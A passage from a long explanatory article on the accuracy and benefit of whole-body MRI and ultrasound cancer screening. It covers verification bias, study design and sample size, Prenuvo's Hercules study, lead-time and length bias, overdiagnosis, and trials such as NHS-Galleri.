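| 3 or higher | 80 | 23 | 29% | 1 |
| 4 or higher | 43 | 21 | 49% | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 18 |

Flagging only people who score 4 or higher would spare 37 people a follow-up but would miss two cancers, one of which the scan had not really found. This is strong evidence that much of the false-alarm problem comes from reporting habits, which radiologists can change. Guniganti and Kierans (2026), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, expect follow-up rates to fall for this reason as evidence-based guidelines spread.

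The Taiwanese program was unusually thorough, however. Its scans took 68 minutes on average and used a contrast agent, which most commercial scans do not, and everyone also had an ultrasound of the thyroid and abdomen. The figures may understate or overstate the scan's accuracy. The hospital did not follow up 10 of the 44 findings rated 4 or 5, so more of them may have been cancer. Most people who scored 2 had no further tests, so a threshold of 4 may miss more cancers than the three known to fall below it.

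In high-risk patients, too, the predictive value depends on which findings count as alarms. *Evaluation of whole-body MRI for cancer early detection in Li-Fraumeni syndrome* describes 325 scans of 75 people with variants of a gene that normally suppresses tumors. Twenty-three scans showed something of concern, and nine of these were cancer, a predictive value of 39%. Another 89 scans showed benign findings that prompted a clinical review, and counting those as alarms too lowers the predictive value to 8%. Cancer turned up in 2.8% of the scans, only about twice the rate in the general population, so the choice of what to count changes the predictive value much more than the patients' extra risk does.

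Moving the threshold for reporting a finding reduces either false alarms or missed disease but increases the other, while a better scan or a better reader can reduce both. A higher threshold discards the ambiguous findings, which are the ones where early detection would have to show a benefit. Kierans and colleagues describe a patient with a 2.1-centimeter kidney lesion that could have been a bleeding cyst or a solid mass. The patient put off the recommended follow-up, and a year later the lesion measured 3.6 centimeters and was cancer. In Taiwan, a lung lesion rated 3 because it looked like inflammation also turned out to be malignant.

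Doctors can also watch uncertain findings instead of acting on them, and a cheap, repeatable scanner might help with this. If scans from Midjourney's spas were ever used to look for disease, radiologists could ignore a lump that had not changed in years. But the benefit may be modest. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 abdominal CT and MRI reports in which checking earlier images would have avoided only 4.1% of the recommendations for more imaging or treatment.

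Frequent scans also bring more chances for error. If errors were independent, a scan that correctly cleared 99% of healthy people would give about 41% of them at least one false alarm over a year of weekly visits. If errors tended to repeat, the scan could flag the same harmless cyst every week until somebody recognized it. At Midjourney's goal of a billion scans a month, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 10 million false alarms a month.

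## Designing a study of accuracy

Prenuvo's analysis of 81,786 reports and Polaris both looked back at records from ordinary business. In a study that can support a claim to detect disease, researchers have to make the decisions that protect its result before the first scan. QUADAS-3, the newest tool for reviewing such studies, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol's outline, reviewers also start with the design, defining the ideal accuracy trial for their question before they examine any real one.

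### Decisions to make before the first scan

Suppose Midjourney wanted to claim that its scanner finds cancer in healthy adults, which it does not claim at present. The protocol would begin by stating the intended use, meaning what the test is for and who should have it, such as "to flag solid tumors of 1 centimeter or more in the liver, kidneys or pancreas of adults aged 40 to 75 without symptoms, so that a radiologist can decide on further tests". The size limit determines which missed tumors count as errors, and the age range largely determines how common the disease will be. Datta and colleagues found that radiologists suspected cancer in 0.5% of Prenuvo customers aged 25 to 34 and in 5.5% of those aged 65 to 74. A predictive value measured in the older group would be badly wrong for the younger one.

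The protocol should list the target conditions and name the test that will confirm or rule out each one, such as a pathologist's report for cancer or an angiogram (an image of the arteries) for an aneurysm. If the team chooses the conditions only at the end, it can look through 50 and report the few that the scan detected well, some of them by luck.

The team should enroll every eligible person in the order they arrive (consecutive enrollment). Staff who are free to choose tend to pass over people who are heavy, anxious or unable to hold their breath, and the scanner is most likely to fail on those people. The results should also include people whose scans are unusable. If 5% of people with cancer have unreadable scans and the scanner detects 80% of the cancers in the rest, it detects only 76% of all the cancers.

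The participants should resemble the people who will eventually have the scan. Several radiologists told RSNA that whole-body MRI may be accessible mainly to people with higher incomes, which could bias the early results. This is a flaw if the company applies the results to the general population, but not if it makes claims only about paying customers.

The software version and the threshold for a positive result have to stay fixed throughout the study. In the Taiwanese program described earlier, moving the threshold by one point raised the positive predictive value from 29% to 49%, so a team that chose its threshold after seeing the outcomes could choose the figure it preferred. If the company updated the software halfway through, it would have tested two versions, each on half of the participants. It could avoid this by saving everyone's raw signals and running the final version on all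 of them. But at 40 gigabytes a slice, a 500-slice Midjourney scan takes up about 20 terabytes, so doing this for thousands of people would be expensive.

The radiologists who read the scans should not know who has cancer, because someone who knows that a patient has a kidney tumor will look harder at the kidneys. Likewise, a panel that uses medical records to decide whether a person had cancer should not see the scan's grade, at least in borderline cases.

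### Finding out who was wrongly cleared

The hardest part of the study is finding out whether people with clear scans really have no disease. Suppose that 10,000 people have the scan, that 150 of them have cancer, and that the scan finds 90 of these cancers, so its true sensitivity is 60%. Only 15 of the 60 missed cancers come to light within a year. If the researchers calculate sensitivity at that point, they count the other 45 people with cancer as healthy. They report a sensitivity of 86%, because the scan found 90 of the 105 cancers they know about.

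This distortion is called verification bias, and it arises when who gets checked depends on the test's result. It affects Polaris too. If nobody checks the people with clear scans, every scanner has a measured sensitivity of 100%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a case of 500 people, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Another 40 people have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and 5 of them have the disease. Among only the people who had a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%, and a specificity of 35 out of 60, or 58%.

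The standard correction assumes that people without a biopsy are as likely to have the disease as those with the same scan result who had one. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found disease, so about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans would have it. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found disease, so about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans would have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The uncorrected figures suggested that the scan missed few cases and raised many false alarms, but the corrected figures suggest that it misses many cases and raises few false alarms.

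However, the corrected figure depends on very few people. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found 2 cases instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With 1 case it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a 5,000-person screening study in which a tenth of the participants had the definitive test. They measured the screening test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75, but five repeats of the study gave corrected values from 0.55 to 0.85. The study was about as precise as one of 100 people who all had the definitive test.

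Statistics can't replace the missing checks, so the study team needs a way to check people with clear scans. It has a few options, and each misses something.

One option is to give participants in an ultrasound study a whole-body MRI in the same week and send anyone flagged by either scan for further tests. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a British study of prostate screening that worked this way. The study recruited 408 men to have an MRI, an ultrasound scan and a blood test, and the staff running each test did not know the results of the others. Men with a positive result on any test were advised to have a biopsy. They were told only that at least one test was positive, so distrust of a particular test could not lead them to refuse.

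This design still misses cancers that none of the tests detect. Of the 403 men with complete results, 221 were negative on all three tests. Only one of these men had a biopsy, which was done because software had marked a lesion on his MRI. The standard correction would therefore count the other 220 men as all having cancer or all being free of it, depending on that one result. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random sample of people with negative results.

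This sample has to be large for a whole-body scan. Suppose the scan in the example cleared 8,000 people, including the 60 with missed cancers, and 1,000 of them, chosen at random, had an MRI that missed nothing. The researchers would expect to find 7 or 8 cancers, but could easily find between 3 and 13 by chance. Scaled up to all 8,000 people, those counts would put the scan's sensitivity anywhere from 46% to 79%. CT could replace MRI and is better for the lungs, but it exposes people to radiation.

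Another option is to wait longer. If 15 of the 60 missed cancers came to light within one year and 30 within two, the apparent sensitivity would fall from 86% to 75%, which is closer to the truth. But a longer wait also brings in cancers that began after the scan, which should not be counted as misses. Waiting also doesn't reveal missed cancers that grow too slowly to cause symptoms, so the study would count the slow-growing cancers the scan finds but not the ones it misses.

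Waiting to see who becomes ill also depends on contacting people later, and phone calls are most likely to miss those who are very ill or have died. Cancer registries, which collect diagnoses across a region, avoid this problem, but they run a year or more behind and don't record aneurysms or fatty livers.

Most studies will biopsy people with abnormal scans and follow up the rest, and this difference can itself cause bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray test of the arteries, and doctors relied on follow-up for the other 74. The paper says such mixtures will probably exaggerate both sensitivity and specificity, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* argues that the bias can go either way. In cancer screening, exaggeration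 is more likely, because the errors in follow-up are mostly missed cancers. A reasonable plan would link every participant to a registry, report sensitivity at both one and two years, and give a second scan to as large a random sample of cleared people as the budget allows.

### How many people

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with the disease, not the number scanned. If Se is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error, the number of cancers needed for a 95% interval is:

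n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 8 percentage points, the study needs about 96 people with cancer (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.08²). At a prevalence of 1.5%, that means scanning about 6,400 people. Halving the margin to 4 points requires four times as many people with cancer, and therefore about 25,600 scanned.

Specificity comes almost free. The roughly 6,300 people without cancer would pin down a specificity of 80% to within 1 point.

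The study needs at least 6,400 participants, or 8,000 if the team loses track of a fifth of them. The number of cancers also varies by chance, from about 77 to 115 when 96 are expected, so it is safer to keep enrolling until enough cancers have turned up. If the true sensitivity is 60% instead of 80%, the margin of error with 96 cancers will be 10 percentage points instead of 8.

These numbers are for cancer as a whole. A separate figure for each organ takes far more people, as a rough calculation for men shows. Among the men in Prenuvo's data with findings suspicious for cancer, 53% had one in the prostate, 9.2% in the lungs or the middle of the chest, and 7.3% in the kidneys. If confirmed cancers followed the same split and 1.5% of men had cancer, a study would need these numbers to estimate each sensitivity to within 8 points:

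| Cancer | Share of men's cancers | Cancers of all kinds needed | Men to scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 96 | 6,400 |
| Prostate | 53% | 181 | 12,100 |
| Lungs and middle of the chest | 9.2% | 1,043 | 69,600 |
| Kidneys | 7.3% | 1,315 | 87,700 |

A company can shrink the study by enrolling older people. At a prevalence of 4%, the study would need only 2,400 participants to include 96 cancers, but the result would support a claim only about people of that age.

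### What each kind of study can support

Few companies start with a study of 6,400 people, and they have no need to. Cheaper designs answer earlier questions.

| Study | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched with known cases | The scanner can show tumors like these | Sensitivity or predictive value in healthy people |
| Multi-reader | Readers do better or worse with AI, and differ from one another by so much | How many cancers a working clinic would catch |
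| Prospective cohort | Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the amount of follow-up, in people like those enrolled | Whether finding the cancers helped anyone |

In an enriched study, researchers recruit people who already have a diagnosis and add some healthy volunteers. They can collect 96 cancers from one hospital within months. Caltech's planned tests on people with liposarcoma are of this kind. Such a study is good for rejecting a bad scanner, because one that can't show large, known tumors is unlikely to show small ones.

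A good result in patients with known tumors is much less informative, because their tumors tend to be larger than those in people without symptoms. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of large tumors and 40% of small ones. If 80% of the hospital's patients have large tumors, its sensitivity there is 80%. If only 30% of the tumors in a screening population are large, the same scanner has a sensitivity of 55%.

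Healthy volunteers also make the scanner look more accurate than it would be in practice. They are often young and slim, with few of the cysts and old scars that cause false alarms. Radiologists who know that half of the scans show cancer also search more carefully than they would if they expected one in 70. Even if the estimates of sensitivity and specificity were unbiased, the predictive value would not apply to a population where the disease is rarer, because it depends on how common the disease is among the participants.

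In a multi-reader study, several radiologists read the same scans, usually once with AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. If 10 radiologists read one scan from each of 200 patients both ways, the study produces 4,000 readings but still has only 200 patients, so the analysis has to allow for chance differences among patients as well as among radiologists. Most such studies are also enriched, meaning they include a higher proportion of abnormal scans than a clinic would see, because paying 10 radiologists to read thousands of normal scans is expensive. These studies are a good way to test whether AI helps radiologists, but they give a poor estimate of how many cancers a clinic would find.

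A prospective cohort study enrolls people before anyone knows who is ill and follows them all. It is the only one of these designs that directly measures the predictive values that matter to a customer, but it is also the slowest, because a large study has to enroll thousands of people and then wait for the last of them to complete follow-up.

### Testing whether a scanner is as good as MRI

To test Midjourney's claims about how its ultrasound scanner compares with MRI, a study should give the same people both scans within a few days, in random order, and have different radiologists read them without seeing the other result. If the study instead compared ultrasound results from one group with published MRI figures from another, differences between the patients could be mistaken for differences between the scanners.

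A study can show that a new scanner is not worse than another by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin, but it cannot prove that the two are exactly equal. Doctors and patients should agree on the margin in advance, because it sets how many more cancers they would accept missing in exchange for a cheaper or quicker scan. With 150 cancers in 10,000 people, a margin of 10 percentage points in the share of cancers found would allow up to 15 more to be missed.

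Suppose that a study with this margin produces 157 cancers:

| | MRI found it | MRI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound found it | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Ultrasound missed it | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 126 | 31 | 157 |

MRI has a sensitivity of 80% and ultrasound 76%. Only the 30 cancers found by one scan and missed by the other affect the difference. MRI alone found 18 and ultrasound alone found 12, a difference of 6 cancers, or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 10.6 points worse for ultrasound to 3 points better. A press release could truthfully say there was no statistically significant difference, but ultrasound has still failed the test, because the data are compatible with a loss of more than 10 points.

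If two equally good scans disagree on 20% of cancers, the standard formula for a study with a 10-point margin gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 ÷ 0.10², or about 157 cancers, for an 80% chance of passing. At 1.5% prevalence, this means about 10,500 people, each scanned twice. A 5-point margin would require about 42,000 people.

Giving everyone both scans also lets the study compare them by the ratio of their detections, here 120 to 126, which doesn't depend on how many cancers both scans missed. Follow-up found 19 of these cancers, but there may be more. If the real number were 59, the difference in sensitivity would shrink from 3.8 points to 3.0, while the ratio would stay the same. A margin set on this ratio therefore avoids much of the verification bias, as long as everyone whom either scan flags gets a proper check. The study also needs a margin for false alarms, since a scanner could match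 MRI's sensitivity by flagging more people.

Researchers should report the results for each organ, because an overall figure could hide a complete failure in one of them. Among the women in Prenuvo's data with findings suspicious for cancer, 20% had one in the lungs or the middle of the chest and 8% had one in the brain. Midjourney's scanner is unlikely to image the lungs or the brain well. If MRI found 80% of every kind of cancer, and the scanner matched it everywhere else but found none of these cancers, the scanner's overall detection rate in women would be about 22 percentage points lower than MRI's. The company could still make an honest claim about the liver and kidneys.

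The study should also report accuracy separately by body size. About 15% of Prenuvo's customers had a body mass index above 30, a much smaller share than among American adults. If a study of similar customers included 157 cancers, only about 24 would be in people with an index that high, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 16 points. The team would have to deliberately recruit more people in this group, because ultrasound's accuracy is most in doubt for them.

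### The software, the radiologist and the service

A study may measure the accuracy of the AI alone, a radiologist using it, or the whole service from the scan to the final diagnosis, and the results can differ a lot. If 100 people with cancer are scanned, the AI might mark the tumor in 88 of them. A radiologist using the AI then dismisses four of those marks as harmless and reports the other 84. Ten of those 84 patients never have the recommended follow-up, or have a second test that misses the cancer, so the service diagnoses 74. The company could truthfully advertise that its AI detects 88% of cancers, but a customer with cancer would have a 74% chance of being diagnosed through the service.

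The right accuracy score depends on the product. If a spa's software gave customers a cancer warning without a radiologist, the AI's own score would be the relevant measure of how accurately scans are read. Prenuvo's radiologists read every scan, so a score for the software alone would be a poor measure of the accuracy of the report a customer receives. To support a claim about the service, a study has to count everyone who enrolls, including those who don't return.

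Studies often evaluate AI software without testing how radiologists use it. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) reports that an AI model for prostate MRI reached an AUC of 0.89 in an international study that also assessed radiologists working without it. Such a comparison can show which is more accurate, but not what happens when a radiologist sees the AI's marks and decides whether to believe them. Fair comparisons of AI with unassisted professionals are also uncommon. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals, of which only 14 tested both on the same patients from outside the data used for development.

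### What STARD-AI asks a paper to report

Readers can judge these choices only if the published paper describes them. According to *TRIAGE*, papers on diagnostic AI often omit how the researchers chose the threshold and handled missing data. STARD, a checklist for accuracy studies last revised in 2015, already covers the basics, including who could take part, how they were enrolled, what the reference standard was and who was blinded to which information. It also calls for a table comparing test results with the reference standard. That table would show how many people the scan flagged, which the Polaris abstract leaves out.

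Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues extended the STARD checklist to AI in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). Kachmar and colleagues explain that more than 240 people contributed to STARD-AI, which adds items the older checklist left unspecified. Researchers should report where the data came from and how they divided them between development and testing. They should also report the model's version, whether others can obtain it, the conditions in which it ran, and how they turned its output into a diagnostic decision. Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, add that the standard covers how experts labeled the images, how the software prepared them, and whether the software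 treats different groups of patients fairly.

How the data are divided matters particularly for frequent scanning. If a customer has weekly scans and the team assigns scans to development or testing at random, scans of the same person will be in both sets. The software can then do well in testing by recognizing people whose scans were used in development. The team has to split the data by person, and a reader can check this only if the paper reports how the split was made.

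STARD-AI covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can comply with it fully. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* includes a statement of adherence to the standard's core principles. The study had 25 patients with each of two liver cancers, which gives a sensitivity of 80% a margin of error of about 16 points. The paper reports its numbers openly, so readers can see how little they support. Statements of adherence also need checking. Kachmar and colleagues describe an analysis of papers that cited CLAIM, another checklist for AI in imaging, in which researchers often declared that they had followed it without supplying the completed form.

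### Hercules against the protocol

Prenuvo's Hercules study aims to measure the accuracy of a commercial whole-body scan. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported plans to enroll 100,000 adults over 10 years at a Prenuvo-sponsored research center near Boston. A copy of the study's public registration on Tundra Space lists a start date of May 2024 and an expected completion date of January 2037.

Several parts of the Hercules design are right. The study is prospective, so radiologists grade each scan before anyone knows the outcome. *The Hercules study*, a 2025 cancer conference abstract by Chodakiewitz, Venstrom and colleagues, reports that radiologists grade each organ on ONCO-RADS and on Prenuvo's own scale, with follow-up 12 to 18 months after the scan. The planned size of 100,000 people is also ample for an overall figure, since at 1.5% prevalence about 1,500 would have cancer, enough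 to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 2 percentage points. Sensitivity for single organs would still be difficult to estimate. If half of the participants were men and cancers followed the split in Prenuvo's data, about 55 men would have kidney cancer, which gives a margin of about 11 points.

Reaching that size will be hard. A single MRI machine scanning 15 people a day, 300 days a year, would take about 22 years to scan 100,000 people. The team has ethics approval to expand to 20 locations, but the registration copies list only one.

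As in Polaris, the main weakness is in how the study will establish whether people with clear scans really had no disease. Chodakiewitz and colleagues plan to compare findings with diagnoses and outcomes at follow-up, but they describe neither a second scan for people with clear results nor a link to cancer registries. If the team relies on what participants report after 12 to 18 months, even 100,000 people will give a precise but biased estimate. Adding registry links, and MRI or CT scans for a random sample of people with clear results, would largely fix this, and the study is early enough to add both.

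The primary endpoints are also unclear. Chodakiewitz and colleagues include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values among them. In the registration, as reproduced in MedPath's *An Observational Study On The Accuracy Of Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging (Wb-Mri)*, the primary endpoint is Prenuvo's own five-point scale, on the grounds that this is the scan's main output, but a scan's own output can't show whether the scan was right.

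Neither document specifies which score counts as positive. Judging by Prenuvo's earlier data, counting 3 or higher on the company's scale as positive would give a specificity not much above 40%, and counting only 4 or higher would give at least 95%. Either cutoff is reasonable, but the team should register its choice before looking at the outcomes.

The registered study's title refers to the general population, but participants must pay in advance and may join through advertisements or because they already wanted a scan. This makes them a fair sample of Prenuvo's customers, but not necessarily of the general population. The company also planned to subsidize at least 10% of participants, partly to reach people on food assistance. This would make the sample more representative, though the payment rule in the registration doesn't mention the exception. The criteria don't explicitly exclude people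 with symptoms or a history of cancer, so results for these groups should be reported separately.

The technology will change before 2037. Prenuvo's earlier data came from two manufacturers' machines and three lengths of scan, and some image types were available on only one make. The Hercules study will need a separate result for each major version of the technology, which will leave fewer participants for each result.

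Everyone named on the abstract is affiliated with Prenuvo or the research center it sponsors, and ASCO, the society that ran the conference, lists the lead author as an employee and leader of the company. But the abstract gives its research sponsor as "None". Company employees often run studies of their own products, and this study does not enroll employees of the study site or the sponsor. Having an outside panel decide who had cancer, without seeing the scan's grades, would remove much of the remaining doubt.

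Hercules does not seem to have published any accuracy results yet. In August 2026, Datta and colleagues described sensitivity and specificity as future work. In December, Prenuvo presented a survey of some participants' worries, taken about 14 months after their scans and described in Imaging Technology News' *Research* (2026). Anyone who joined in the study's first year has now passed the 18-month mark, so Prenuvo could publish a provisional table comparing their scan results with their diagnoses.

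Chodakiewitz and colleagues also list the stage at which cancers are found, the time to diagnosis and cost-effectiveness as endpoints. Hercules scans every participant, so it has no comparison group to show what would have happened to them without a scan.

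## Whether earlier detection improves health

The argument for scanning healthy people assumes that scans find disease before symptoms appear and that treatment works better when it starts earlier. It also assumes that the patients who benefit gain more than other people lose through false alarms and needless treatment, and that people can ignore unimportant findings. A study of accuracy can show only that scans find disease, so even a flawless result from Hercules would not establish the rest of the argument.

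### The case for scanning everyone, often

Midjourney argues that people want "as much data as you can get" about their health, so that they can compare themselves with the general population, discuss the results with doctors, trainers and AI, and improve their habits. Much of this doesn't depend on finding cancer. For example, someone who sees the fat around their liver shrink after two months of dieting may be more likely to keep going.

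The best evidence that repeat scans also help doctors judge lumps comes from CT scans of heavy smokers' lungs. In the American National Lung Screening Trial (2011), radiologists judged lung lumps, called nodules, mainly by size. They flagged 24% of scans, and 96% of those flags were false alarms. In NELSON (2020), a Dutch and Belgian trial, radiologists rescanned people with uncertain nodules after a few months and referred those whose nodules were growing fast. About 2% of scans led to a referral, and 44% of the referrals found cancer. Screening prevented deaths in both trials.

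In his first Astral Codex Ten post on the scanner, Scott Alexander described what might make this work for the whole body. If spas collected ultrasound scans from billions of people, developers might train an AI to tell dangerous tumors from harmless lumps better than any radiologist can. Enough computing power might even allow imaging through bone. He also considered whether an AI reader could keep to a strict threshold under pressure from frightened patients. He called the plan a bet that AI will help ultrasound in particular, since by the time it does, it might have improved MRI just as much, or cured cancer. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, in *Midjourney's whole body ultrasound*, objected that AI can't enhance information the machine never captured.

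To learn which lumps are dangerous, an AI that reads scans would have to train on lumps whose outcomes are known. A chain of spas offering scans would need to link them to its customers' medical records for many years. The most informative customers would be those whose doctors left a lump alone, because once a surgeon removes a lump, no one can find out what it would have done.

### Why survival figures flatter screening

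People whose cancer is found by a scan usually live longer after diagnosis than people whose cancer is found after it causes symptoms. This would be true even if treatment did nothing, for three reasons.

Lead time is the interval between the day a scan finds a disease and the day symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. Suppose a cancer would cause symptoms at 65 and kill the patient at 68. A scan finds it at 61, but treatment makes no difference and the patient still dies at 68. Survival after diagnosis has risen from three years to seven. In a group of such patients, the five-year survival rate would rise from 0% to 100%, although none of them would live longer.

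Length bias arises because slow-growing cancers are detectable for longer. Suppose that every year 100 people develop a fast cancer, which a scan can detect for six months before symptoms, and 100 develop a slow one, which it can detect for five years. On any given day, 50 people have a detectable fast cancer and 500 have a detectable slow one. Suppose also that 20% of patients with fast cancers and 90% of those with slow ones survive, regardless of when treatment starts. Then 84% of the patients found by a one-off scan will survive, compared with 55% of all patients.

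Frequent scans reduce this distortion, which counts in Midjourney's favor. A yearly scan would catch about half of the fast cancers, and a monthly scan nearly all of them. But even a monthly scan would find them only about five and a half months before symptoms, which helps only if treatment works better when it starts that much earlier.

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused harm. Suppose that 10,000 people have no scans, and over 20 years 120 of them are diagnosed with cancer and 40 die of it. In a similar group who do have scans, 150 are diagnosed and 40 die. The share of cancer patients who die is lower in the scanned group (27% rather than 33%), but the scans have saved nobody, and 30 people have had treatment they didn't need. Their doctors can't tell which 30, because an overdiagnosed patient looks the same as a cured one. Patients' stories of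 cancers caught in time are therefore weak evidence that scans save lives.

A randomized trial avoids three biases that can make earlier detection look more helpful than it is. Researchers randomly assign people to get scans or not, then count the deaths in each whole group from the day of assignment. Earlier diagnosis doesn't change when the count starts, both groups have a similar mix of fast and slow cancers, and finding cancers that would never have caused harm doesn't lower the number of deaths.

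### Organs where trials have given an answer

| Trial | People | Deaths from the disease per 10,000, screened | Deaths per 10,000, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer, US (2011) | 78,000 women | 30 | 26 |
| Ovarian cancer, UK (2021) | 203,000 women | 58 | 61 |
| Lung cancer, US (2011) | 53,000 heavy smokers | 133 | 166 |
| Aortic aneurysm, UK (2002) | 68,000 men aged 65 to 74 | 19 | 33 |

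Davenport and Reeder cite the American ovarian cancer screening trial in their *JAMA* editorial. The comparison group had 176 ovarian cancers. Doctors found 212 in the screened group, according to University of Michigan Health, but no fewer women died, and more than 1,000 had unnecessary surgery. Davenport told MedCity News that about 15% of such operations cause complications, which would mean more than 150 women in this trial.

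The British trial is a harder case for supporters of frequent scanning because it tested a similar approach. In the arm shown in the table, 51,000 women had a yearly blood test, and a program checked each woman's results for changes over time to identify who needed an ultrasound. Screening raised the number of cancers found at stage I (confined to one organ) by 47% and cut the number found at stage IV (spread to distant parts of the body) by 25%. Yet after about 16 years, it had not significantly reduced deaths from ovarian cancer. Yearly ultrasound scans, given to a second group, did not significantly reduce deaths either.

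South Korea is a clear example of overdiagnosis. Davenport told MedCity News that thyroid screening there raised diagnoses 10- to 15-fold from the 2000s without saving any lives, while surgeons removed thousands of thyroid glands. Some patients suffered nerve damage or hormone deficiencies. Because this evidence comes from a national trend rather than a trial, it can't rule out a small benefit. But if the additional cancers had been dangerous, treating them earlier should have visibly reduced deaths.

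Lung CT screening reduced lung cancer deaths even though most of its alarms were false. In the American trial, people who had CT scans had 20% fewer lung cancer deaths than people who had chest X-rays. In NELSON, screened men had 24% fewer than unscreened men. A single ultrasound scan of the aorta, the body's main artery, cut deaths from aneurysms by about 40%. Both kinds of screening were offered to people at high risk, and surgeons could remove a small lung tumor or repair a bulging artery in time. The aneurysm trial is the best precedent for ultrasound screening, since university prototypes can already show the aorta.

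### Is a whole-body scan different?

Patel and colleagues object that the *JAMA* editorial extrapolates from failed screening programs for ovarian and thyroid cancer to a scan that looks for many other conditions. They are right that the failure of screening for one organ doesn't predict failure for another, as the lung and aneurysm trials show. But a whole-body scan also covers the thyroid and, in women, the ovaries, so its customers risk the known harms of screening those organs, whatever benefit they may get from screening the others. Prenuvo could avoid much of the harm seen in Korea by not reporting small thyroid nodules.

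The Prenuvo letter also calls the evidence of harm from whole-body MRI limited. This is true, but the evidence of benefit is no better, and people who feel well have little reason to accept the risk of a scan when neither its harms nor its benefits have been measured. Durand, one of the letter's signatories, told MedCity News that similar criticism in the 1980s or 1990s might have kept patients from getting mammograms. But the first randomized trial of mammography had begun in New York in 1963, and by 1985 a Swedish trial had reported 31% fewer deaths from breast cancer. Prenuvo says it has published 50 papers, but none reports a randomized trial that counts deaths.

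The closest thing to a fair test of Prenuvo's broader idea, checking for several conditions at once, is a Danish trial called DANCAVAS (2022). Researchers invited about 17,000 men aged 65 to 74 to a CT scan for aneurysms and hardened heart arteries, with checks of blood pressure, heart rhythm, cholesterol and diabetes. After more than five years, 12.6% of the invited men had died of any cause, compared with 13.1% of about 30,000 men who were not invited. The invited men's death rate was 5% lower in relative terms, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% lower to no difference. Checking for several conditions at once may well help, but the effect was small even in older men.

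### A blood test for many cancers

The largest trial of screening for many cancers at once used blood tests instead of images. The test, GRAIL's Galleri, looks for chemical marks typical of cancer on fragments of DNA in the blood. The University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* reports that more than 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 gave three blood samples over two years. Researchers ran the test for only half of them, and both groups kept their usual cancer screening.

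The NHS-Galleri trial aimed for 20% fewer cancers at stage III or IV, according to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*. It missed this goal. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* reports 3% more late-stage cancers in the tested group, with an interval from 8% fewer to 14% more. The tested group had 14% fewer stage IV cancers, and the reduction grew from 9% in the first round to 22% in the second and 26% in the third.

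Reports disagree about whether the fall in stage IV cancers was statistically significant. The interval runs from 0.2% to 26% fewer, which just excludes no effect, but when a trial misses its main goal, researchers treat its other results as needing confirmation. A useful test should produce growing reductions after the first round finds the cancers that had already built up. But if stage IV fell and the combined total of stages III and IV didn't, stage III must have risen. Some of the additional stage III patients probably avoided stage IV. Others may have had a cancer found during the trial that would otherwise have been found after it ended.

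The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that screening of all kinds found 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the comparison group, a difference of 883. The Galleri group had 646 fewer cancers diagnosed in other ways, mostly after symptoms, so about three-quarters of the additional cancers found by screening replaced later diagnoses. The other 237 were either cancers that would have surfaced after the trial or overdiagnoses. Longer follow-up can separate them, because the comparison group's total will eventually catch up except for the overdiagnoses.

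Levin-Scherz reports that 52% of people with a positive Galleri test had cancer, compared with 5% in the earlier example of a 12-organ scan. Despite the fewer false alarms, the trial did not meet its goal. An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* answered "an unambiguous 'no'" to whether the test was ready for the whole population. Even the FDA advisers who backed its approval in September wanted the word "early" removed from its detection claims, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026).

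### What can stand in for deaths

The Galleri researchers counted late-stage cancers because deaths take much longer to accumulate. This is risky, because women screened in the British ovarian trial had fewer late-stage cancers but not significantly fewer deaths. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* describes an analysis of past trials for five types of cancer. One of the researchers who did the analysis said that the link between late-stage cancer and deaths is unknown for many of the cancers the new tests detect. GRAIL replied that the analysis centers on tests for single cancers, and it stands by its choice to count late-stage cancers.

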